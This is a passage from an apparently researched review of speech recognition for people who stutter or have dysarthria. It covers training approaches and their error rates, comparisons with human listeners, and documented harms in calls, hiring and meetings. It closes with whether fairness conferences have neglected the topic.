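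The researchers worked on guidelines for labelling stuttered speech in three stages. First, they compared the original SEP-28k labels with those by researchers who stutter, interviewed two AI professionals who stutter and have labelling experience, and drafted the guidelines. They then tried the draft on speech samples with AI professionals who stutter and speech therapists who specialise in stuttering, and revised it as problems came up. Finally, people who stutter reviewed the labels on recordings of their own speech.

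Annotators who stutter noticed cues that other annotators tend to miss, such as changes in breathing, which they used to identify a block or to tell one kind of stutter from another. Engineers often cut stretches without speech from recordings before training a recogniser, to save computing time. This also removes the silences and breaths that mark a block. Tang and colleagues advise against this trimming. A model trained on the trimmed recordings would have little chance to learn that a long silence can fall in the middle of a sentence.

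Even people who stutter and specialist therapists often heard the same clip differently. Tang and colleagues conclude that sound alone may not be enough to identify every stutter. For example, a speaker may have swapped a difficult word for an easier one, which no listener could detect. They therefore argue that when annotators disagree, a dataset should keep their different interpretations instead of forcing one label.

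That is a sensible policy for research on stuttering, but engineers usually need one correct answer to train on or score against. It also slightly weakens the case against SEP-28k. If experts disagree, some of the labels that the researchers who stutter changed may have been defensible, and the low agreement scores reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the annotators' inexperience.

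## How far can more data and personal models close the gap?

Further training on impaired speech has roughly halved the word errors of general recognisers. After training on one person's recordings, some recognisers that had been useless to that person got about nine in ten words right when the person read aloud. Both methods help much less with conversation and with the most severe impairments. Training on artificial impaired speech requires the least effort from speakers, but in the clearest test so far it helped only a speaker with a mild impairment.

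### One model for everybody

A general recogniser that a developer has trained further on speech from many people with speech impairments is the easiest option for users, because a new user can start talking right away. Whoever collects that speech has to recruit the speakers and pay for the transcripts.

Zheng and colleagues measured what more training data can achieve in the 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge, which used about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people. Teams could train on 290 of those hours, from 369 speakers. The organisers kept the test recordings on a private server and ran the teams' systems there. They based the final ranking on 50 speakers who were not in the training data.

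Of the 22 teams with valid systems, 12 had a lower word error rate (WER) than Whisper large-v2 had with no extra training, and 17 beat it on SemScore, the organisers' measure of preserved meaning. A team from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan won on both measures, with a WER of 8.1% against Whisper's 17.8% and a SemScore of 88.4% against 75.9%. The next four teams had WERs between 10.0% and 11.6%.

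The winners started from Parakeet, NVIDIA's open recogniser. They used software to match each transcript to its recording, cut long recordings into single sentences, trained Parakeet on the pieces, and averaged the weights of several saved versions of the model. Their leader told the Speech Accessibility Project that they had tested only "a simple approach". Other teams tried more elaborate methods, such as having a large language model correct the transcripts, and ranked lower. But the recordings alone were not enough, since ten teams with access to the same data failed to beat an unmodified Whisper on WER.

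The gains differed by condition. The top five systems averaged a WER of 10.1% for speakers with Parkinson's disease, down from Whisper's 17.1%, and 7.4% for speakers with ALS, down from 16.9%. The larger gain for ALS is surprising, because people with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the training speech. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less. The winning system's average WER per person was 5.1% for ALS (standard deviation 3.3 points) and 9.6% for Parkinson's disease (standard deviation 14 points), so it must still have failed badly for a few people with Parkinson's disease. The test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a stroke for separate results.

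In a smaller experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model on the project's first release, which contains only speakers with Parkinson's disease, and tested it on people from a reserved group of 21. The overall WER was 10.7%. It was 7.1% for the speakers whom an older recogniser had transcribed best and 30.5% for those it had transcribed worst. These groups are based on how well a machine transcribed the speech rather than on a clinical judgement of severity, and the worst-transcribed group can have contained only a few people.

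Singh and colleagues then tested the same model on TORGO, whose dysarthric speakers have cerebral palsy or ALS, and got a WER of 39.6%. They present this as surprising transfer between conditions, but they give no TORGO score for the model before training. The four most severely affected speakers averaged about 62%. Without extra training, the larger Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 52.9% on four severe TORGO speakers, probably the same people, in the 2025 comparison of commercial services. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ, but it gives no sign that training on Parkinson's speech helped people with severe cerebral palsy.

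Other groups have since cut errors by about half on the project's recordings. Moure and colleagues did so with Voxtral, whether or not they included clinical details about the speaker. dys-asr's openly available model, *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, has a WER of 11.5% on development data from the project's second challenge, compared with 24.6% for the version it started from. None of these tests has a control group, so they don't measure how much of the gap is left.

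### One model for each person

A developer makes a personal model by training the same kind of recogniser further on recordings of the one person who will use it. That person typically reads a few hundred prompts aloud, and the training adjusts some or all of the model's weights. The developer then tests the model on new sentences to check whether it has learned the voice or only memorised the prompts.

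Google showed on a large scale that personal models could work. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) built models for 432 people who each recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median WER was 4.6%, against 31% for a general recogniser of the time. Tomanek and MacDonald (2021) report in a Google blog post, *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset*, that the median WER for people with severe impairments fell from about 89% to 13% on home-automation phrases such as "Turn on the TV". They changed only the five lowest of the encoder's eight layers, which kept the model from fitting too closely to a small set of recordings.

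Most people needed to record only a little speech to train a personal model for simple commands. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (Tomanek, 2022), 79% of 195 speakers reached the accuracy target for home automation with 18 to 20 minutes of recordings. Both Google studies left out people who could not or would not record that much, and tested the models on the same kinds of phrases the speakers had recorded for training.

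More recently, researchers have tested whether recordings of other people can reduce the burden further. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* compares four training strategies on TORGO's eight dysarthric speakers. The cleaned recordings totaled only 132 minutes, and the researchers kept the test prompts out of training, which avoids a common problem with TORGO, where the same prompts appear in both training and test data. The table gives the average WER when they changed only the encoder, which worked better than changing only the decoder.

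| Further training | Small Whisper | Medium Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 61.4% |
| Other dysarthric speakers | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| The user's own recordings | 36.5% | 31.1% |
| Other dysarthric speakers, then the user's own recordings | 32.6% | 28.4% |

The last row, where the combined strategy looks best, reports the best of seven versions of the model for each speaker. The versions differed in which speaker the researchers had set aside to monitor training. Averaged over all seven, the small model's WER was 36.5%, the same as with personal recordings alone. The stronger argument for training on other speakers first is therefore that each person needs to make fewer recordings. With that training, 128 personal recordings gave a WER of 36.4%, while 256 recordings without it gave 37.0%. For speakers with fewer than 256 recordings, the second condition used all they had.

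Results also varied widely around the average. The small model's WER fell from 149% to 51% for the speaker with the worst initial results, from 89% to 57% for another, and from 7.1% to 6.6% for the speaker with the mildest impairment. Even with their best model, six of the eight speakers still had more than a quarter of their words wrong.

### What a lot of recording buys

Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, collected much more speech from one German speaker, whose dysarthria comes from a viral brain disease. The speaker read fairy tales aloud at home for 92 hours, with great effort and long breaks. The team adapted a model using these recordings and put it into a phone app that displays what the speaker says and can read it out in a synthetic voice. The speaker could correct the text, which gave the team another 8.8 hours of recordings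 from everyday use.

| Speech used for training | WER on fairy tales | WER on everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All the read training speech, about 90 hours | – | 7.8% |
| The read speech plus the corrections | 9.7% | – |

The last 75 or so hours lowered WER on fairy tales by only one point. They seem to have helped much more in everyday use, where WER fell from 16.1% to 7.8%. But the everyday reference transcripts were the deployed model's own output, corrected by the speaker. A model that repeated a mistake the speaker had overlooked would be scored as correct, so 7.8% is probably too low. The other everyday figures are less affected by this problem, and they show that a model trained on an hour or two of reading did well on fairy tales but poorly on everyday speech.

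Huber and colleagues got their best results by adjusting all of Whisper's weights. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, gave error rates 15% to 39% higher with the same amount of speech. But it needs far less computing power, which makes personal models practical for people without a laboratory. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes a model that Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, built for his own voice on consumer hardware. On 100 new sentences, the WER of Whisper large-v3 fell from 30% to 12%. Condado and Lobo estimate that others would need a few hours of transcribed speech and a couple of days of computing on a graphics card. The recordings never leave the user's machine, while the German app sends speech to a server.

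Long recording sessions are also dull. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe, who told the researchers that reading prompts was "a drag" and brought a sense of futility. They replaced most of the reading with scripted dialogues on subjects the teenager liked. A synthetic voice played one character, and the teenager repeated the other's lines during the pauses. The script fixed the words and their timing, so the researchers did not have to transcribe these recordings by hand. Dialogue sessions averaged 420 words, compared with 230 for reading. The team collected nearly 38 hours of recordings and published 33 of them.

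### Artificial impaired speech

Developers might generate recordings of impaired speech with a computer, since real ones are so hard to get. They can clone a disabled speaker's voice and use it to produce new sentences, or alter recordings of fluent speakers until they sound impaired. Either way, the developer knows the words in advance and needs no transcriber. *DARS* (2026), for example, describes a system that generates speech with dysarthric rhythm to train Whisper. The main expense is computing, and cloning may need only a few seconds of real speech from each person.

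But the speech generators also learned from fluent voices. Anuprabha, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025), in *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of TORGO speakers with F5-TTS, a system trained on 100,000 hours of public recordings. A recogniser made fewer errors on the cloned speech of people with moderate and severe dysarthria than on their real speech. The clones kept much of each speaker's identity but lost much of the impairment that a recogniser needs to learn.

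The team then trained a recogniser on real recordings, on clones, or on both, and tested it on real speech:

| Training data | Mild dysarthria | Moderate dysarthria | Severe dysarthria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 53.0% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| Clones only | 76.7% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Real recordings and clones | 36.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% |

Adding clones cut WER by 16 points for mild dysarthria but raised it by five to seven points for the other groups. Each result comes from a single speaker, and the recogniser was poor to begin with, so the sizes of these changes mean little. The pattern is what one would expect if the clones were too clear.

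Nadrchal and colleagues had the same problem with the Czech teenager. None of the three neural voice-conversion systems they tried could imitate the speech adequately. They then used simple signal processing, replacing the tone of fluent voices with noise, slowing the recordings to a quarter of their speed and inserting short silences. The result sounded closer to the teenager, but clear differences remained. Artificial speech seems to be least convincing for people who have very few real recordings.

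### Do people understand any better?

People often understand impaired speech better than recognisers do, which partly answers the objection that a recogniser can hardly be biased if people do no better. Dam, Berta and colleagues (2026), in *Dysarthric Speech Intelligibility Evaluation*, asked 25 Hungarian listeners to rate the intelligibility of 15 speakers with dysarthria from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with scores derived from four recognisers' errors. For mild dysarthria, listeners with training in speech therapy averaged 0.73, listeners without it 0.80 and the recognisers 0.60. For healthy speakers, people and machines were only a few hundredths apart. The recognisers scored higher than listeners only for severe dysarthria, with 0.33 against 0.21 and 0.28, and only three speakers were in that group. The two scales may not match exactly, because listeners rated the speech rather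 than transcribing it, but the results still show a gap for mild dysarthria when human listeners are the standard.

The objection is right that strangers also struggle to understand severely dysarthric speech. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested human listeners and three off-the-shelf systems on one severely affected Dutch speaker, and both groups had average word error rates above 70%. But models trained on that speaker's recordings reduced the rate to somewhat above 23%, which shows that the audio contained much of the information needed to recognize the words.

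*Computer outperforms humans in speech recognition*, an article in Delft University of Technology's news magazine Delta, describes a model the same research group built for a teaching assistant with dysarthria. Building it took more than eight hours of usable recordings, which he found very tiring to make. Visitors to a science festival got 35.5% of his words right, and the model got 86.4%. At the time of the article, he could not yet use the model in his classes.

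Green and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2021. Three speech professionals each transcribed 30 recordings per speaker. On average, the personal models made fewer errors than the professionals, and their advantage grew with the severity of the impairment. These comparisons favour the personal models, which have trained on hundreds of the speaker's sentences.

Comparisons with people who know the speaker are fairer, but they are hard to set up. Mulfari, Cardile and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria*, worked with an Italian woman whose stroke had left her with both conditions. A model limited to 13 command words recognised 72.7% of her words, while 12 rehabilitation professionals who knew her averaged 56.8%. Some of the model's lead probably came from having only 13 words to choose from, since the professionals could answer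 with any Italian word.

In the Czech study, eight strangers transcribed 25 recordings of one to three words with a character error rate of 118%, meaning they made more errors than there were characters. Four of the teenager's assistants averaged 71%, and the personal model's rate was 57%. The best assistant, at 42%, was one of the researchers and was used to working from sound alone. In daily life the assistants also read lips and ask questions, so their results on isolated recordings understate how well they understand the teenager.

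Strangers and off-the-shelf recognisers fail largely because neither has had enough exposure to the voice. Condado's family understands him easily, and Lobo, who needed an interpreter when they met more than 25 years ago, now follows him almost perfectly. A stranger's failure to understand someone therefore does not show that a recogniser must fail too. The objection is stronger in the Czech case, where a model trained on about 27 hours of the teenager's speech still got more than half the characters wrong on those short recordings. Part of the message may be missing from the sound, although the team used a small version of Whisper for speed, and a larger one might do better.

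### Accuracy in conversation

*How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* (Cave, 2024) shows what these error rates mean in daily life. The study followed three people with ALS in the United Kingdom for up to a year. Cave filmed them talking to a friend or partner while Relate, Google's app for building a personal recogniser, captioned what they said. Users had to record at least 500 phrases, and Relate then gave them a forecast of its accuracy based on a sample of generic phrases. Cave transcribed the conversations and calculated the actual word error rate. Cave and another speech therapist also judged whether each caption kept the speaker's meaning.

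| Speaker | Phrases recorded | Relate's forecast WER | Actual WER, by session | Captions that kept the meaning, by session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pam | 3,707 | 15–35% | 38.2–53.2% | 26.5–49.1% |
| Bob | 2,284 | 15–35% | 33.6–42.5% | 27.3–50.0% |
| Elsbeth | 1,180 | Under 15% | 30.6–34.5% | 13.0–40.0% |

Elsbeth's error rate was at least twice what the app had forecast. After 1.4 hours of training, the German speaker had a similar ratio of errors in everyday use to errors in reading. Published error rates for personal models mostly come from short or read phrases, as Relate's forecast did, so error rates in conversation will probably be considerably higher.

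Elsbeth had the lowest error rates of the three, yet in most sessions fewer of her captions kept their meaning. Which words the app got wrong seems to have mattered as much as how many, and it handled names especially badly. It helped when users recorded extra words that mattered to them. Before Pam recorded 50 names, 70% of her remarks containing one of them lost their meaning in the captions; afterwards, 24% did. Bob's figure fell from 69% to 15% and Elsbeth's from 95% to 45%, though these are based on only 13 and 11 remarks respectively. But people cannot easily predict what they will talk about. Elsbeth also recorded technical terms for meetings with her university supervisor, then decided not to use the app there because she worried how her supervisor would react to mistakes.

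The conversations went better than the captions. Pam's friend looked at the screen about 7% of the time, and said that even a wrong word could give her the sound of the right one. Elsbeth's partner looked about 40% of the time, but he understood much of what she said and seemed to look mostly to check the app. When the exact words mattered, such as at the doctor's, Pam used a whiteboard. Elsbeth said the app was "not for serious conversations".

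Using the app took considerable effort. All three had been using it for some months when the filming began. Elsbeth had to take regular breaks from recording because of fatigue. Pam needed help from her husband and Cave to set up the app, and she later found that more than a hundred of her recordings were silent or otherwise unusable, which the app had not alerted her to. She also blamed herself for its mistakes: "This is my fault when I'm not understood by Relate." Condado and Lobo publish their instructions so that families can follow them, but someone who struggles with a phone app is unlikely to train a model at home.

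Results from three volunteers cannot show how often such a tool succeeds, and Google's models have probably improved since. The contrast between phrases and conversation is harder to dismiss because it also appears in other systems.

### What the new methods have not solved

Spontaneous speech is difficult even for models trained on a lot of impaired speech. In Singh and colleagues' test, WER was 7.9% on commands for a digital assistant, 8.1% on read sentences and 19.3% when people answered in their own words. Some of those answers lasted up to two minutes, longer than Whisper can process at once, so the team had to split them. Live conversation adds the problem of delay. The Czech system takes about 2.5 seconds to respond, which the teenager accepts because human listeners usually take longer. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference,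 has accepted its second challenge as a 2026 competition. This time the organisers have also supplied recordings for measuring delay.

For languages other than English, the evidence comes mostly from single cases. Relate worked only in English, and the Speech Accessibility Project collects only English. Nadrchal and colleagues had to train Whisper on ordinary Czech, which it recognized poorly, before adapting it to impaired speech. English recordings may still help with other languages. The co-founder of Callyope, a French company that took part in the 2025 challenge, said that training on the project's data had also improved its results in several other languages, but the company gave no figures. Users cannot count on product updates to help, either. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg tested Dutch recognition on several groups, including people with dysarthria, and found that new versions of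 commercial systems did not always improve accuracy or narrow the differences between groups.

Voices also change, and a personal model learns the voice as it was during recording. The comparison of four training strategies leaves this problem to later research, although ALS and Parkinson's disease both get worse with time. The German app has one way to keep a model current, which is to train it on the corrections the speaker sends back. That works only while the person can still speak and has the energy to make corrections. During the study, Bob's speech declined from understandable about half the time to "occasional words decipherable". His WER rose by only a couple of points, perhaps because it was already about 40%, but he went from looking at the captions 9% of the time to 29%. Cave thinks Bob may have been using the app to measure how much of his speech he had lost.

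## What happens to people whom speech recognition misunderstands?

People who stutter report that voice assistants interrupt them, that automated phone lines make them repeat themselves, and that they sometimes give up. Most of this evidence comes from surveys. In employment and medical care, where a mistake could do far more harm, claims about the effects rest on a few formal complaints and a good deal of inference. Researchers have measured error rates much more often than they have studied the consequences.

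### Voice assistants and dictation

In 2022 Lea and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 Americans who stutter, and 25 said that voice assistants "always" or "often" cut them off.

| Reason for not using it more | Voice assistants (59 people) | Dictation (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts me off | 61% | – |
| It doesn't understand my speech well enough | 58% | 56% |
| I don't want others to hear me talking to it | 37% | 31% |
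| Speaking takes too much physical effort | 22% | 33% |
| It isn't useful to me | 10% | 20% |

Better recognition would deal with the first two reasons but not with the effort of speaking. Still, 53 of the 61 participants were at least somewhat interested in an assistant that could understand them accurately. Some of the others said typing would always be easier.

Some phones already offered a partial remedy by letting the user hold down a button while speaking, so the software didn't have to guess when the person had finished. All 27 participants whose devices had this feature found it useful.

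A newer survey of 40 people who stutter, by Toyin and colleagues, suggests that the problem persists. About 42% used no voice-based AI tools, and those who did often rated products such as Siri as barely accessible or worse. But the survey had no comparison group of fluent speakers, and many fluent people don't use voice assistants either, so bad experiences can't account for all of the 42%.

*Everything Counts* cites earlier research in which people with dementia were similarly frustrated when they paused briefly mid-sentence and the assistant started a new reply.

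### Phone lines

Automated phone menus are harder to avoid than voice assistants because the business, not the customer, chooses them. STAMMA's *2025 Report on Phone Accessibility* (2025) reports a September 2025 survey of 356 people who stammer (the usual British word for stutter). Of those who described their last call to a business, 24% had trouble with an automated voice system, 14% said the other end hung up on them, and 20% did not get what they had called for. One caller repeated a 14-digit tracking number to a machine about ten times and ended up in tears.

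Speech recognition was responsible for only part of this. Staff probably caused most of the other problems: 32% of callers had their words guessed or assumed, 31% had someone talk over them, and 5% heard laughter. STAMMA doesn't report how many of the failed calls involved a machine. It recruited respondents through its own members and online community, and people with a bad call to describe may have been more likely to answer.

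STAMMA estimates that people who stammer make 43 million calls a year to British businesses, and says that 65% of those calls go wrong. Both numbers are rough. The 65% comes from 249 calls that respondents described in full. For the 43 million, STAMMA assumed that people who stammer use the phone for 32% of their contacts with businesses, compared with 68% for the general public. It took the 32% from the way people contact the charity itself.

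Security checks are particularly difficult. People who expect to get stuck on a word often switch to another, but they can't do that with their own name or date of birth, and 94% of respondents found such details hard to say at least sometimes. STAMMA recommends letting callers type them on the keypad and giving them an early way to reach a person.

STAMMA's campaign page *End The Phone Call Nightmares* says that failed calls can leave people locked out of bank accounts or unable to book a doctor's appointment, but gives no figures. Speech recognition may not always be at fault. Some banks use voice authentication, which checks who is speaking rather than what they say, and Lin and colleagues report that it gets less accurate as a voice changes with age or illness.

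Some respondents said the phone was the only way to reach the business they needed. Others had a relative take over the call. One described an emergency reporting system that worked entirely by voice, with no keypad option.

### Captions and meetings

Speakers can usually fix dictation errors before anyone else sees them, but in a video meeting everyone reads the captions as they appear. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the extra work of correcting bad transcripts in *Cripping AI*, a FAccT paper written mostly by researchers at AImpower.org. They also object that captioning systems remove stuttered sounds by default. They write that many people who stutter want the option of verbatim captions, which make stuttering an ordinary thing for colleagues to see.

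One of Apple's participants complained that dictation software put every filler into a text message until it made no sense. A caption, unlike a text message, appears alongside the speaker's own voice, so a product with only one setting for fillers will suit some users badly.

The evidence on meetings consists of interviews and argument, and none of it measures whether colleagues misunderstood anyone or thought less of them. Fear of that reaction can be enough to stop people from using captions, as it did with Elsbeth, the woman with ALS who decided not to use her captioning app with her university supervisor.

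### Job interviews and monitoring at work

HireVue, an American company, sells a video interview system that records applicants' answers to set questions. It can automatically transcribe the answers and score the transcripts. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed charges against HireVue and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, on behalf of a woman they call D.K. She is Deaf and Pawnee and speaks English with a deaf accent.

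According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had worked for Intuit every tax season since late 2019 and earned regular bonuses. When she applied to become a seasonal manager in 2024, Intuit asked her to take a HireVue interview. She requested a human captioner so that she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but she could not find a way to turn them on and had to use the Chrome browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her that August. She later received a feedback email advising her to be more concise and to "practice active listening", a comment she calls "deeply offensive" in her account for the ACLU of Oklahoma.

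D.K. says she experienced the trouble with the captions herself. The claim that HireVue's software also misheard her answers and marked her down is an inference. The ACLU supports it with research on other speech recognisers, including a 2024 study in which recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It does not cite a transcript of D.K.'s interview.

Both companies deny the charges. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI-based assessment in the interview, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, the claim about an algorithm scoring her answers fails, but the dispute over captions remains.

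An earlier episode in the complaint is better evidence about speech recognition, and HireVue's denial does not apply to it. In D.K.'s first season, Intuit used software to check how closely staff followed their scripts on customer calls. She scored badly, and the ACLU says that she and her manager traced this to the software misrecognising her words. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done about the measurement. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat, although callers had rated her well. This is still an allegation, and Intuit calls the whole complaint "entirely without merit", but it links a recogniser's errors directly to a change in someone's job.

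The charges went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a case page from Public Justice, one of the groups representing her, lists no outcome, and no ruling or settlement had become public by early December 2026.

In a newer complaint, the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department on 6 October 2026 to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests (ACLU, 2026). The complaint is mainly about a test of how well applicants read emotions in faces, which the ACLU says resembles diagnostic tests for autism. The ACLU also raises concerns that Criteria's AI video interviews could work worse for disabled applicants and people with accents, but its announcement does not describe an applicant whose speech the software misunderstood.

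It is also an inference, though a reasonable one, that automated interviews harm people who stutter or have dysarthria. Gerlach Houck, Herring and colleagues state that the software used to process interview answers cannot consistently understand stuttered speech. The closest measurement Lin and colleagues mention is that commercial recognisers transcribed the answers of applicants speaking a second language less accurately than those of native speakers. Whether such errors led to a lower score or a lost job would depend on how the employer used the transcript.

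### Medical records

The evidence on medical transcription is weaker still. Lin and colleagues list wrong medical records among the physical risks of speech technology. They cite research in which recognisers made more errors on accented speech in medical dictation, and other work in which such errors included wrong drug names and doses. But clinicians normally do the dictating, so a patient's speech impairment matters only when software transcribes the consultation.

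Whisper's transcripts of recordings from AphasiaBank included invented sentences, some of which gave people illnesses they had not mentioned. Such errors could be a risk in a stroke clinic that uses speech recognition for patients' notes, because many of its patients have aphasia. The AphasiaBank recordings were research interviews, however, and no doctor relied on the transcripts. It is unknown how often a clinician would notice an invented sentence in a patient's notes.

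### Voice control for people who cannot easily type

Many people with limited use of their hands can use a computer by speaking. Lea and colleagues point out that research on voice control for this group often assumes that speech input works for them. Cerebral palsy, ALS and Parkinson's disease can affect both the hands and the speech muscles, so recognisers work worst for some of the people who most need voice control.

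Even the best commercial service got about half the words wrong for the four TORGO speakers with severe dysarthria. These error rates were measured, but their effect on someone who can't fall back on a keyboard is inferred. The usual workarounds, such as holding down a button or typing the request, require working hands. Someone who can do neither must rely on the recogniser or on another person, and relying on another person takes away the independence that voice control was supposed to provide.

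### Repeating, masking and giving up

When a recogniser fails, the user usually does the extra work. In Apple's survey, of the 59 people who had used voice assistants, 22 often or always reworded what they said because of errors, as did 22 of the 45 who had used dictation. A failure can also make the next attempt worse. One participant said that being cut off by a smart speaker created "a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse".

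Masking, such as hiding a stutter by switching words, adding fillers or avoiding difficult sounds, is harder to count. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić link this constant self-monitoring to anxiety, exhaustion and withdrawal, but the research they cite on masking mostly concerns human listeners. The closest experiment they describe with software was about race, not disability. Among its 108 participants, Black people who used a voice assistant with a high error rate reported lower self-esteem, and white people did not. People with speech impairments might well react similarly, but the experiment did not test this.

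The usual accuracy measures also don't detect masking. If a speaker expects to block on "Thursday" and asks for an appointment on Friday instead, the recogniser can transcribe the sentence perfectly, with a word error rate of zero, even though the appointment is on the wrong day.

Some people stop using a service altogether. In the STAMMA survey, 14% said their last call had put them off phoning and another 25% said it had caused them stress, while 20% felt more confident afterwards. In STAMMA's *I find myself avoiding the phone completely*, a person who stammers recalls avoiding phone interviews for years after someone laughed at every answer. By the time the writer felt confident enough to use the phone again, automated voice recognition had become a new obstacle.

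### Whether low use makes the next product worse

Several researchers worry about a feedback loop. A recogniser works badly for people with speech impairments, so they use it less. A company that trains on its customers' recordings then collects less of their speech, and its next recogniser works badly for them too.

Higher error rates for people with speech impairments are well established, and training on more impaired speech reduces them. The evidence for another part of the loop, that errors lead to lower use, is mixed. About 32% of the participants in Apple's survey used a voice assistant daily, compared with an estimated 57% of the general US population, but the two figures come from different surveys. If errors were driving people away, those with severe stutters would be expected to use assistants less than those with mild ones, but they did not report noticeably lower use. With about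 20 people in each group on average, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

*Assessing the Handicapping Impact of Voice Disorders on Human and Automated Communications* reports on a survey of 88 people with and without voice disorders. Those with voice disorders had more trouble with automated voice systems, but there was no significant difference in how often the two groups used them. People with voice disorders may have had little choice, since businesses such as banks answer calls with automated menus.

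Even if errors explain the whole difference in Apple's survey, they would only modestly reduce the data from people who stutter. If 1% of the population stutters, and people who stutter are 56% as likely as others to use an assistant daily (32 divided by 57), they would make up about 0.6% of daily users. They would be scarce mostly because they are a small group. The loss could be much larger for people with severe dysarthria, and counting users misses some of that loss. Eight of Apple's 61 participants said that wake words rarely or never worked for them, and a command that never wakes the device leaves no recording to learn from.

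Nobody appears to have measured the whole loop. A company would have to track how much impaired speech its products collect, improve recognition for those speakers, and see whether the amount rises. Companies don't publish such figures. They could also get recordings without waiting for people to return to a product that has failed them, since Toyin and colleagues surveyed people who stutter and found that most were willing to donate their speech.

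## Have fairness venues really neglected speech impairments?

Before 2024, the main conferences on algorithmic fairness seem to have published little about impaired speech beyond passing mentions. From 2024 to 2026 they published at least five papers centred on the recordings or experiences of people who stutter or have aphasia, so "neglect" is now too strong a word. But two small groups of researchers contributed to all five, and there still seem to be no papers centred on dysarthria or voice disorders.

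The two conferences are FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), run by the computing society ACM, and AIES (AI, ethics and society), run jointly by ACM and the AI research association AAAI. Both began in 2018.

### One sentence with four citations

The complaint about neglect comes from *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024), a FAccT paper about the datasets used to test whether algorithms are fair. In a paragraph on disability, they write that research on biases across speech impairments "has not gained traction in algorithmic fairness venues". They give four citations but no count of such research in those venues.

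Their examples of this research are Green and colleagues' 2021 study of Google's personal recognisers, from the speech technology conference Interspeech, and Hidalgo Lopez and colleagues' 2023 study of dysphonic speech, from a journal for head and neck surgeons. They also cite two works on disability and fairness, a 2022 FAccT paper by Buyl and colleagues about hiring and a 2019 article by Trewin and colleagues in the newsletter *AI Matters*.

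Four citations are too few to show that fairness venues have neglected speech impairments, and the paper by Buyl and colleagues, published at one such venue in 2022, does mention them, though as an illustration. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, summarise its example of software that analyses video interviews. Such software might cope with an applicant who has a visual impairment or a gap in their CV, but fail with one who has a speech impairment. The remedy they describe is software that can process sign language, which would not help the many people with a stutter or dysarthria who don't sign.

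In the sentence just before their complaint, Simson and colleagues also cite a FAccT paper to show that data on speech disorders are scarce. It is *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets*, the 2023 paper with a questionnaire for dataset makers.

Their own study could not test the claim about speech, because it examined 142 papers that used tabular datasets. Such datasets typically have a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or income. Audio recordings don't fit that format, so the sample could not include tests of speech recognisers. The claim is best read as the impression of people who know the fairness literature well.

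Their search method would also have missed most work on impaired speech. They started with papers from 2014 to June 2021 at FAccT, AIES, several large machine-learning conferences and a number of workshops, kept those with "fair", "bias", "equal", "disparate" or one of a few similar word stems in the title, and checked the results by hand. *Careless Whisper*, the FAccT paper on Whisper's invented sentences, has none of these in its title. Neither do the 2026 aphasia audit, the StammerTalk paper *Our Collective Voices* or the AIES paper in which Li and colleagues asked people who stutter how to govern their recordings. All four appeared after June 2021, but the title search would have missed them even without the date limit.

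Simson and colleagues did check newer papers, whatever kind of data they used. They took 2023 papers from FAccT and ICML, a large machine-learning conference, again selecting by title but this time requiring the word "fair". They kept only quantitative studies of group fairness, which compares a system's errors or decisions across groups and aims for small differences.

### Counting papers on disability

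The evidence that fairness researchers have neglected disability in general is much stronger. Simson and colleagues compared eight sets of human-rights and anti-discrimination rules from around the world. All eight protect race, religion, and sex or gender, and five protect disability. Yet only three of the 36 datasets in their sample included any information on disability or health, and none recorded religion. They could identify, or at least guess, the protected attributes used in 233 experiments, and none of these experiments used disability or health.

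Little had changed in the 2023 papers, which contained isolated experiments on disability and none on religion. Judging by the percentages in the paper, the check of the 2023 papers covered only 64 uses of datasets.

Recording disability in more datasets might not be enough, because researchers often drop or merge small groups. Simson and colleagues showed this for race in COMPAS, a widely used dataset on American defendants that has six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that described their processing in enough detail, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept all six. People with dysarthria or a stutter would be a small group in almost any general dataset, so the same practices would remove them or hide them under "other".

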